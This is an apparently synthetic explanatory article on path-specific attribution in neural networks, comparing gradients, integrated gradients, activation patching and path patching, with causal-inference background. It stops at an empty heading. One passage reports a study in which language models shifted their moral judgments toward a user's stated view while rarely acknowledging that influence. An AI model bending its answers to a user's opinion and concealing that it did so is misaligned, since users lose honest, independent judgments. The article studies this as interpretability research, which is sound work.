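# Path-specific attribution in neural networks: how pruned influence graphs compare with full gradients and activation patching

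## How a network's output divides into paths

Path-specific attribution methods explain what a neural network does by tracing the routes along which an input or internal value affects the output. They are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. They usually score the routes or their parts and keep only the few that score highest, which leaves a graph small enough for a person to read. Gradient attribution and activation patching are more general alternatives. Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a value, over all routes together. Activation patching replaces the value with one from another run of the network and measures how much the output changes. The three can give different answers for the same network and input, and the reasons are easier to see when the network is drawn as a graph. Most of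 the evidence comes from language models.

### Nodes, edges and the chain rule

A computation graph shows the arithmetic that a network performs. Each value is a node, and an edge (an arrow) runs from one node to another when the second takes the first as a direct input. Values only flow forward, so no chain of edges leads back to its starting node. A path is a chain of edges from a source node to a target node, such as from an input word to the output. The interpretability literature also uses "path" for a straight line between two inputs, but here it always means a chain of edges inside the network.

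Researchers can choose how finely to divide a network's graph into nodes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) note in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that merging or expanding nodes need not change the computation, so a whole layer may be one node or thousands. They also point out that a set of paths contains strictly more information than a set of nodes, because two paths may pass through the same node even if only one of them matters.

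Each edge has a local derivative, the rate at which the node at its head changes when the node at its tail changes slightly. The chain rule of calculus combines these. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, give it in the form that matters for this subject, for a source node s and a target node t:

dt/ds = the sum, over every path from s to t, of the product of the local derivatives along that path

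The left side is the full gradient. Each product on the right is the influence of one path, and it has a sign.

In their small example, f = eˣ + (x − y)·y, the input y reaches the output by two paths. One goes straight into the multiplication, where the local derivative is x − y. The other goes through the subtraction (local derivative −1) and then the multiplication (local derivative y), which gives −y. The two paths sum to x − 2y. This matches the derivative with respect to y of the expanded function, eˣ + xy − y².

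When x = 2 and y = 1, the two paths carry +1 and −1, so the full gradient is zero. y affects the output along both paths, but in opposite directions, so someone who looked only at the gradient would think y had no effect.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Layers read from it and add their results back to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

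stream after attention = stream + the outputs of all attention heads

stream after the MLP = stream after attention + the output of the MLP

At any depth, the residual stream is the embedding plus everything earlier components have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 20 directly, without the signal passing through any component in between, so in a graph of the network each component has an edge to every later component that reads the same stream.

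Attention heads move information between positions, and Elhage and colleagues split this work into two separable operations. The first determines which positions the information comes from. The head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it may attend to, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The second operation determines what information is moved. The head multiplies each position's vector by a fixed matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. The head's output is a linear function of these vectors as long as the attention pattern is held fixed. If the pattern can change, an earlier component can also affect the output by changing the weights.

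An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each of these blocks, and once more before the output, modern models normalise the stream, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The division complicates attribution because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so every contribution rescales all the others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that treating the standard deviation as a constant avoids this problem by making normalisation linear. Finally, an "unembedding" matrix turns the last stream vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the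 softmax function converts the logits to probabilities.

Ferrando and colleagues show how paths appear in the simplest possible case, with two layers, each reduced to a single matrix (W₁ and W₂), and an unembedding matrix U. Multiplying everything out gives

output = xU + xW₁U + xW₂U + xW₁W₂U

The output value is exactly the sum of four terms, one for each path. The direct path skips both layers, two paths use one layer each, and the last uses both.

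Real networks have nonlinear layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a two-layer example with nonlinear layer functions f₀ and f₁, whose output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. It has the same four paths, but two of them now meet inside f₁, and f₁ of a sum generally does not split into one part for each addend. If a and b are the slopes of f₀ and f₁ at the inputs they receive, the derivative of the output is ab + b + a + 1, with one term for each path. The division into paths is therefore exact for the derivative of any such network, but the output divides only if the network is linear or has been made linear by freezing its nonlinear parts, as attribution graphs, a later method, do. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from this difference between the derivative and the output.

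### Why nobody lists the paths

Two blocks with a bypass around each give four paths, and each further block doubles the number. A model with 12 layers has 24 blocks, counting attention and MLP separately, which gives more than 16 million paths at a single position. Counting each attention head separately or including paths between positions makes the number larger still.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, counted paths in BERT, a Google model that fills in blanked-out words. Their main version is small, with 6 layers of 8 attention heads each, and their sentences average more than ten words. The coarser of their two graphs, whose nodes are the vectors at each word and layer, has at least a million paths. The finer one, which adds heads and bypasses as separate nodes, has at least 10¹¹. With ten words, a path in the coarser graph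 can start at any of ten positions and pass through any of ten at each of five intermediate layers, which gives 10⁶ paths. In the finer graph, the choice of eight heads at each of six layers multiplies that by about 262,000.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, computes the sum over all paths without listing them. It works backwards from the output and stores at each node the derivative of the output with respect to that node. All paths through the node share this stored value, so the algorithm visits each edge once, and its running time grows with the number of edges, not the number of paths. But it returns only the total, which does not show whether a few paths dominate or millions contribute a little each. Du and colleagues name this as the shortcoming of inspecting gradients alone. Finding out which paths matter requires searching for them or scoring whole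 sets of paths at once, as Lu and colleagues do with their "influence patterns".

### The quantity to explain

A language model outputs tens of thousands of logits, but an attribution needs a single number, so researchers usually use the difference between two logits. For "she ___ happy", Lu and colleagues take the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". This narrows the question from why the model predicts "is" to why it predicts "is" rather than "are". Under softmax, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities.

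*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives several reasons for using the logit difference between two candidate answers. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so a component that favours verbs in general gets no credit for choosing the right one. The difference is also a mostly linear function of the residual stream, unlike probabilities, so the components' contributions can be added up. And it changes gradually, whereas accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips. However, an attribution for "is" against "are" covers only that contrast, and may not explain why the model predicted a verb at all.

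### Direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for effects that travel by different routes comes from causal inference. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may promote clots by acting on the body, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The pill's total effect on the risk of thrombosis combines the effects of both routes.

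Pearl's definitions compare a reference setting of the cause with a new one. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream responds. The natural direct effect is the change when the cause changes but every intermediate variable keeps its reference value. The natural indirect effect is the change when the cause stays at its reference setting but the intermediate variables take the values they would have had under the new one. The same idea extends to any chosen set of paths. These quantities are hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but a researcher can run a network twice on any inputs and copy any value from one run into the other.

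*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph. A layer's direct effect on a logit is what its output contributes through the residual stream straight to the unembedding. Its indirect effect passes through later attention heads and MLPs. Researchers can compute the direct effect by applying the unembedding to the layer's output, but measuring indirect effects requires an intervention, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes.

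A layer's direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, getting the total effect by replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. But when they knocked out one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution, and MLP layers that had been suppressing the favoured answer suppressed it less. The direct effect alone would therefore have overstated how necessary the removed layer was.

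Direct and indirect effects also don't have to add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too. Yet the treated patient, who gets both, recovers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same thing happens in transformers, because the residual stream bypasses every component. The total effect is then the sum of a direct effect, an indirect effect and an interaction between them. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly. Otherwise, any attribution of the total effect has to count it somewhere.

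### Three questions about one output

Asking how a value affected an output can mean asking how sensitive the output is to that value, how the output would change if the value were replaced, or which path the effect takes. The three questions have different answers even for the earlier function, f = eˣ + (x − y)·y at x = 2 and y = 1.

At y = 1, the gradient of the output with respect to y is zero, but changing y from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. Both results are correct, because the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Sending the new value only along the direct path lowers the output by 1, and sending it only through the subtraction raises the output by 1. These two effects sum to zero, so the fall of 1 when the new value is sent along both paths comes entirely from the interaction between them.

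Someone auditing a model often has to judge the path by which an input affects the output. Pearl's other example is a hiring dispute, in which the court asks whether the employer would have acted the same had the applicant been of a different sex and everything else had been equal. The plaintiff alleges a direct effect of sex, so an effect that runs through qualifications is outside the dispute. Suppose a company screens applicants with a language model, and an auditor receives a trace that shows a path from qualifications to score. The trace may reproduce nearly every decision and still omit a weaker path from the applicant's first name that decides only the close cases. The auditor would then wrongly clear the model of direct sex discrimination.

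There is evidence that traces go wrong in roughly this way. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested "circuits", small subnetworks proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The prompts mention two people and repeat one of the names, and the model should continue with the other. With everything outside the circuit set to average values, the circuits matched the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. An auditor who used one of these circuits to investigate a mistake would mostly be studying a mechanism that does not produce the mistake. When the researchers restored selected attention heads that a published circuit leaves out, the share of the model's errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, with almost no loss on the correct ones. Much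 of what produced the errors was therefore in parts that the circuit had left out.

Researchers may not catch this with the scores they use to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automated methods. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on a standard measure matched the model's answers less well on new prompts. They attributed this partly to the test, which replaces the signals around a circuit and so runs it under conditions that don't occur in the whole model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected misrankings. These errors concern how well circuits match the model's answers, which is an easier standard than identifying the correct route.

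## Gradient attribution across all paths at once

Backpropagation computes gradients efficiently, and three methods are commonly used to turn them into attribution scores. The formulas below are for a network's input, but the same methods work for internal nodes.

### Local slope, extrapolation and average slope

Plain gradient saliency uses the gradient itself as the score. For an output F and an input with components x₁, x₂ and so on,

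saliencyᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

This is the local slope. It doesn't measure how much xᵢ contributed, since a component whose value is zero can still have a steep slope.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain multiplying the gradient by the input by analogy with linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. In a network, the score is how far the output would fall if xᵢ went to zero and the slope stayed constant. The slope usually changes, and if the output has levelled off at the current input, the score is zero even for a component that made a large difference. Replacing zero with the node's value on a second input gives the gradient estimate of patching.

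Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid the levelling-off problem. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding. The method then averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient calls per input.

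If the model is linear and the baseline is zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same scores. They come apart when the slope varies, as it does for the earlier function f = eˣ + (x − y)·y at x = 2 and y = 1:

| Method | Score for x | Score for y | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.39 | 0 | – |
| Gradient times input | 16.78 | 0 | 16.78 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline x = 0, y = 0 | 7.39 | 0 | 7.39 |
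| Integrated gradients, baseline x = 2, y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by 7.39. Gradient times input predicts a drop more than twice as large, because eˣ is much steeper at x = 2 than at smaller values of x. Attribution also depends heavily on the baseline, as the last two rows show, with y getting no credit in one and all of it in the other.

### The sum property

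In both integrated-gradients rows, the scores add up exactly to the difference in output between the baseline and the input. This is the sum property, which the literature on integrated gradients calls "completeness". It follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). As α rises from 0 to 1, all the components move together, each at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so

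dg/dα = the sum over i of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating each term on the right gives IGᵢ, by definition. Therefore

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = F(x) − F(x′)

The argument requires the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as standard networks are. The equality is only approximate with a finite number of steps.

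This property fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, where x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. The output rises by 1. Integrated gradients credits all of that to x₁, which limits the result. A rival method from economics switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input one half. They concede that the choice between the two methods is somewhat subjective.

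Further requirements narrow the choice. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that a method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder, if it has the sum property, gives zero to features with no effect, and is linear. Linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's maximum curvature times the number of features, so these methods nearly agree on nearly linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the requirements too restrictive and keep only linearity in their own framework.

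### Why integrated gradients is called a "path method"

Sundararajan and colleagues call integrated gradients a "path method", and the term is still used. A recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defines path-based methods as those that integrate gradients along a continuous curve in input space. Some variants replace the straight line of integrated gradients with another curve, such as one that gradually brings a blurred image into focus. Every point on the curve is a complete input to the network. The gradient at each point sums over all chains of edges through the network, so integrating along the curve gives no information about individual routes.

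No such method can tell the paths apart. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. They call this implementation invariance, and gradients with respect to the input always satisfy it. For example, the earlier function can be expanded to eˣ + xy − y². At x = 2 and y = 1, y now affects the output through xy, with influence +2, and through −y², with influence −2. In the original form, the influences along its two paths were +1 and −1, but every gradient score is the same in both forms.

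This requirement is sensible when the question is which inputs matter, because it keeps the scores from depending on how the network happens to be wired. Path-specific attribution has to violate it, because it describes that wiring. Applying integrated gradients to an attention head or a neuron helps somewhat by showing that the node matters, but the score still combines all the routes from that node to the output.

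### What the full gradient includes and what it hides

Unlike traces that freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation, the full gradient includes the derivatives through both. If an attention head gives position j the weight aⱼ and takes the vector vⱼ from it, a small change earlier in the network changes the head's output by

the sum over j of (aⱼ · dvⱼ + daⱼ · vⱼ)

The first term is the change in the information the head moves, and the second is the change in its attention pattern, which determines the positions it moves information from. A trace with frozen attention patterns keeps only the first term. If a head's main role is to select the right earlier word, the trace shows what the head copied from that word but not how it selected the word.

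Even the full gradient can understate the second term. Under softmax, the derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its own matching score is a(1 − a), which is about 0.01 for a head that puts 99% of its attention on one position. Little gradient therefore flows through the choice of position, even though a large enough change to the query would make the head attend elsewhere.

Normalisation can make an even bigger difference. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its own standard deviation, so doubling the whole stream vector leaves the logits practically unchanged. The slope in that direction is therefore practically zero, and so is gradient times input summed over the vector's components. If the standard deviation is frozen, the logit difference becomes linear in the vector, and the same sum equals the whole logit difference, apart from any constant terms. Both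 results are correct, but the full gradient measures how the logit difference changes as the stream grows or shrinks, while the frozen version divides the existing logit difference among the components.

The full gradient doesn't show the contributions of individual paths, and when paths with opposite signs cancel, averaging over a line of inputs may not reveal them. On the line from x = 0, y = 0 to x = 2, y = 1, the two paths from y in the original function carry +α and −α, which cancel at every point, so y scored zero with the zero baseline.

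### Randomisation checks

The best-known early test of gradient methods comes from image classification, where researchers often judged a method by whether its heat maps looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method's maps stay the same in these checks, the method can't be explaining what the network learned.

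Plain gradients changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced the same maps no matter how many layers were random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, and the scores' absolute values kept much of their ranking. But the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

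*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, found that the outcome of the checks depends on the task and data. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. The checks are therefore less reliable for ranking methods than they first appeared. They are also only a minimum standard, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

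### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, set a harder test. Their user sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. They measure a decision rule by its specificity (how reliably it accepts the first description when that one is true) and its sensitivity (how reliably it rejects the first when the second is true), each for the least favourable model. For every method that is linear and has the sum property, they prove that

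specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Random guessing scores exactly 1. The theorem applies to integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where the sum property forces the score to equal F(x) − F(x′), the difference between two heights on a curve. Many curves pass through those two points, some rising at x and others falling, so the score doesn't determine which way the model's output moves near x. The general proof constructs, for any score and any behaviour near the input, a model that has both. It requires the baseline to reach outside that neighbourhood and the class of models to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary networks can represent. The plain gradient has no baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can reliably detect whether a model is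 sensitive to sufficiently small changes.

Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones constructed for the worst-case theorem, so they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the effect, or which features had unusually large effects. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

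They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This works but can require many evaluations. They estimate that testing whether a model with a known limit on its slope responds to a 5% change in any of ten features takes about 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90%.

Later papers have mostly tried to work around the result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if some of the features are correlated, but proves that scores for groups of features can succeed. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores instead of deriving them from a formula. At each step they keep roughly the k highest-scoring components, for a random k, move the others towards their values on another input, and adjust the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. They point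 out that this produces only a ranking, which need not satisfy the sum property, and that it directly optimises the task of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. On the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well selected components preserve a model's behaviour, their method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

The theorem still applies to integrated gradients, but how much it matters depends on the question. It describes behaviour close to the original input. Finding small sets of components that preserve the model's answer involves replacing values with those from another input, and in tests by Arora and colleagues, integrated gradients did this about as well as their own method. If only one value differs from the baseline, the sum property makes that value's score exactly equal to the effect of replacing it.

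When many values differ from the baseline, integrated gradients divides their joint effect among them, so one value's share may differ from the effect of replacing that value alone. In the example with the zero baseline, y has a share of zero, but setting only y to zero lowers the output by 1. The theory doesn't determine how large such gaps are in a real language model.

### Integrated gradients against ablation in language models

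Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested two small open models, Gemma-4-E4B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models read an account of a moral conflict and judged whether its writer was in the wrong. Some prompts added that the user thought the writer was in the wrong. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. Yet a search of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's acknowledged the suggestion.

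To locate the suggestion's influence, the researchers held each response fixed and compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the suggestion. They trained a small module to edit the residual stream near the middle of the model, at every token, so that the probabilities under one prompt moved towards those under the other. They then used integrated gradients, with 16 steps from no edits to the full edits, to assign each token's edit a share of the improvement. For each response, they removed the five highest-scoring edits and five random ones, one at a time, and reran the later layers after each removal.

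| Score compared with the effect of removal | Gemma, median rank correlation | DeepSeek, median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients clearly beat a gradient-free control, the size of the edit, though the control did fairly well for DeepSeek. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, since half of it consists of the highest-scoring edits, which are easy to tell from random ones. When the researchers included every token in ten responses, the correlation was lower, and they attributed this to noise among the many tokens with scores near zero. RelP, a modified gradient that freezes the normalisation divisor but not the attention patterns, did poorly. It also changes how gradients pass through nonlinear functions and uses a single gradient instead of an average,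 so we can't tell whether freezing was the cause.

These scores apply to edits by an added module, so Im and colleagues checked their findings on the unmodified models. High scores had clustered on the wording of the question and on filler such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation. Patching the models' own activations at those positions closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random positions closed much less of the gap, but patching the high-scoring positions still left more than four-fifths of the suggestion's effect unexplained.

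## Activation patching, path patching and their gradient estimates

Activation patching makes a full-sized change to an activation and reruns the model, so it captures saturation and interactions that a single gradient misses. It takes much more computation than a gradient, and the result depends on which value the researcher substitutes and into which run.

### The three runs

A patching experiment starts with two prompts that differ in whatever the researcher wants to trace. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". They call the first the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt. The experiment then takes three runs:

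1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one node with its saved clean value and let everything downstream recompute.

Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

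An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The researcher repeats the third run for every node of interest. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how models count letters, with "apple" in the clean prompt and "ada" in the corrupted one.

The experiment can't detect anything the model does identically on both prompts, such as working out that the answer should be a city, because patching it has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that researchers can use this to choose what they study. Patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum shows where the model represents the language, while patching between sentences about the Colosseum and the Louvre shows where it handles the landmark.

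### Restoring a value or breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, called noising, puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary to keep the behaviour.

The two can disagree completely. Suppose that the output depends on two components, A and B:

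| How the output depends on A and B | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Break A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No change | Output fails |
| Either one is enough | Output recovers | No change |

Both arrangements occur in transformers. A later attention head may need the output of an earlier one, and some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails.

Denoising a late node can also overstate its importance, because its clean value already contains the results of earlier computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, but restoring the head alone has no effect because the neuron still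 lacks "Peace". Noising shows that the neuron, the head and both words are necessary.

### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers have used four main replacements for an activation: zero, its average over many prompts, its value on another prompt, and its value after adding random noise to the word embeddings. The choice can change how well a circuit scores.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a node's activation, and later components may rely on the node's usual average as a constant. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that setting nodes to zero gave noisy results, so they used averages. Replacing an activation with its average removes whatever varies across the chosen prompts and keeps whatever they share.

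Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt for activation patching, adding random noise and swapping in a similar word. Earlier research with noise had found that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but hardly any with swapped words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. The two methods also picked out different attention heads in a second task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally enter. For example, one head known to help with the second task appeared to harm it under noise. They don't dismiss the noise results, however, and swapped words gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

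Sometimes the disagreement is informative. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this rate to 82.5%. Giving the head its value from a prompt with a different number left the rate at 88.0%. These results are consistent with their guess that the head helps recognise that a number comes before the hyphen, whatever the number is.

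### Path patching: one edge in GPT-2

Patching a node changes the input of every later component that reads it. If patching node A changes the output C, the effect may be direct or may pass through an intermediate node B. Path patching separates these cases by sending the new value only along chosen paths.

Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of their examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Working backwards from the output, they found three "Name Mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output.

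They then tested which earlier heads make the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John" by changing their query vectors. For each candidate head, the procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its values.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names and save the candidate's output.
3. Run the original sentence with the candidate's new output in place and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Save the query vectors that the Name Movers would now compute.
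4. Run the original sentence once more, overwriting only those query vectors, and measure the logit difference.

In the third run, freezing the other heads stops the change from reaching the queries through those heads. In the fourth run, the candidate head has its original output again, so any change in the answer must come through the queries.

Patching any one of four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) caused a significant drop. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four "S-Inhibition" heads because these heads normally reduce attention to the subject of the sentence. The connection from S-Inhibition heads to Name Mover queries is one edge in their circuit of 26 heads. In a finer graph, that edge covers several paths, because the third run recomputes the MLP layers between the heads,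 and those layers can carry part of the effect.

To find out what the S-Inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some sentences changed the names but kept their positions, and others swapped the positions. The resulting logit differences fitted a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

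P is +1 if the information about the position of the first "John" is correct and −1 if it is inverted. T is +1 if the information about the repeated name is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is inverted. The heads therefore transmit mainly the repeated name's position and, to a lesser extent, its identity.

### Path patching for any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the technique to any set of paths. In the two-layer example from earlier, they give each occurrence of the input its own label:

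f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each copy of the input now feeds exactly one path. To patch only the path through both layers, a researcher replaces x₃ with another input and keeps the other copies unchanged. The layer f₀ then runs twice, once for f₁ and once for the output. A deep network would need an enormous number of copies, but all the patched paths share the same replacement input, so the software can compute repeated parts once and reuse the results.

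They mostly use path patching to test explanations. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, gives all the others a different input, and checks how much the output changes. They tried it on "induction", in which a model continues a repeated sequence, such as predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the standard explanation, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a second, the "induction head", uses the mark to find what followed the current token last time.

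The standard explanation had the right components, but its paths accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads in a small two-layer model. Adding paths on which other first-layer heads pass along the token at their own position raised the figure to 48.6%. Matching up to three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also made earlier words more likely to recur in general, and including the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%.

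A set of paths can pass this test and still be incomplete. For example, if identical components decide the output by majority vote, any majority of them can reproduce it. Paths that cancel each other on the tested inputs also count as unimportant, because they all receive the same replacement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose this deliberately, but the paths may stop cancelling on other inputs.

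### Path-specific effects in people and networks

The concept of a path-specific effect comes from causal inference. Pearl's paper on direct and indirect effects, first published in 2001, defined the effect transmitted through a restricted set of paths without holding the variables on other paths constant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that path patching computes a deterministic version of this effect. Patching a single node in a clean run gives Pearl's natural indirect effect through that node.

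In studies of people, some of these effects are impossible to estimate, however much data there is. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl identified the obstacle in 2005. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), it arises when a chosen path leads from the cause to some variable W, and both a chosen and an unchosen path lead from W to the outcome. W is called a "recanting witness" because it would have to pass on different values along the two paths, like a witness who changes their testimony.

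Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure, which reduces the risk of a heart attack directly and also lets patients exercise more. A researcher wants only the part of the effect that runs from the drug through blood pressure and exercise to risk. Write W(1) for a patient's blood pressure with the drug and W(0) for the pressure without it. The effect is

risk(W(0), exercise(W(1))) − risk(W(0), exercise(W(0)))

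In the first term, the patient exercises as if the drug had lowered their blood pressure, while their heart responds to the pressure they would have had without it. Nobody can observe both pressures in the same patient at the same time. Knowing how each varies across a population isn't enough, because the answer depends on how the two are related within each person. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) cites a proof that the data do not determine the required distribution when there is a recanting witness.

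Even effects without this problem can require strong assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes a path-specific effect that researchers can estimate only by assuming that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds.

The calculation is still possible in a neural network, because the researcher can run the network on both inputs, keep both values of W, and give one to each path. For example, the S-Inhibition heads feed both the Name Movers' queries and other components. In the patched run, the queries reflect one set of names and everything else reflects another. The calculation is exact, but it describes a mixture of two runs that might never occur on a real prompt.

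### Attribution patching

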